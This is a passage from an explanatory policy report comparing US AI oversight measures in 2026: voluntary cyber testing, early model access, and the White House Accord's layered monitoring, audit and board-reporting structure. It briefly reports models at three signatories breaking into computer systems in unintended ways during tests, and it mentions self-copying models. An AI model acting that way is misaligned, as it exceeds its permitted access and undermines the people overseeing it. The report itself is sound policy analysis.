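This goes further than Biden's order by letting officials examine the model itself, not just read the developer's account of its tests. It is weaker in other respects. Developers can refuse, and the test covers only cyberattacks, whereas the reports under Biden's order also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Officials may also get less warning than under Commerce's proposal, which would have let them learn of some training runs six months in advance.

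The voluntary scheme is private, although Commerce had published its compulsory one for comment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the secrecy in August, after a White House meeting with the largest companies. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the scheme. It makes sense to keep the test questions confidential, but it is harder to see why the terms of participation should be kept from companies that might want to take part.

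Early testing had already begun under separate agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share unreleased models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them too, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

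The accord covers some risks that Biden's agencies neglected. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways, as models had recently done in tests at three of the signatories. NIST's misuse guidance had left out accidental harm.

The largest difference is that red-team results went to the Commerce Department under Biden's order but go to the company's own board under the accord. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

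| Measure | Models covered | What developers provide | Who receives it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Mainly above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures, test results | Commerce, in confidence | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | The public and the state | Yes |
| June 2026 order | Those with high scores on a classified cyber test | Early access to the model | Federal agencies | No |
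| September 2026 accord | Frontier models | Internal and outside audits | The company's board | No |

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They would then have minimum internal standards, and aim to hold a board review, by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.
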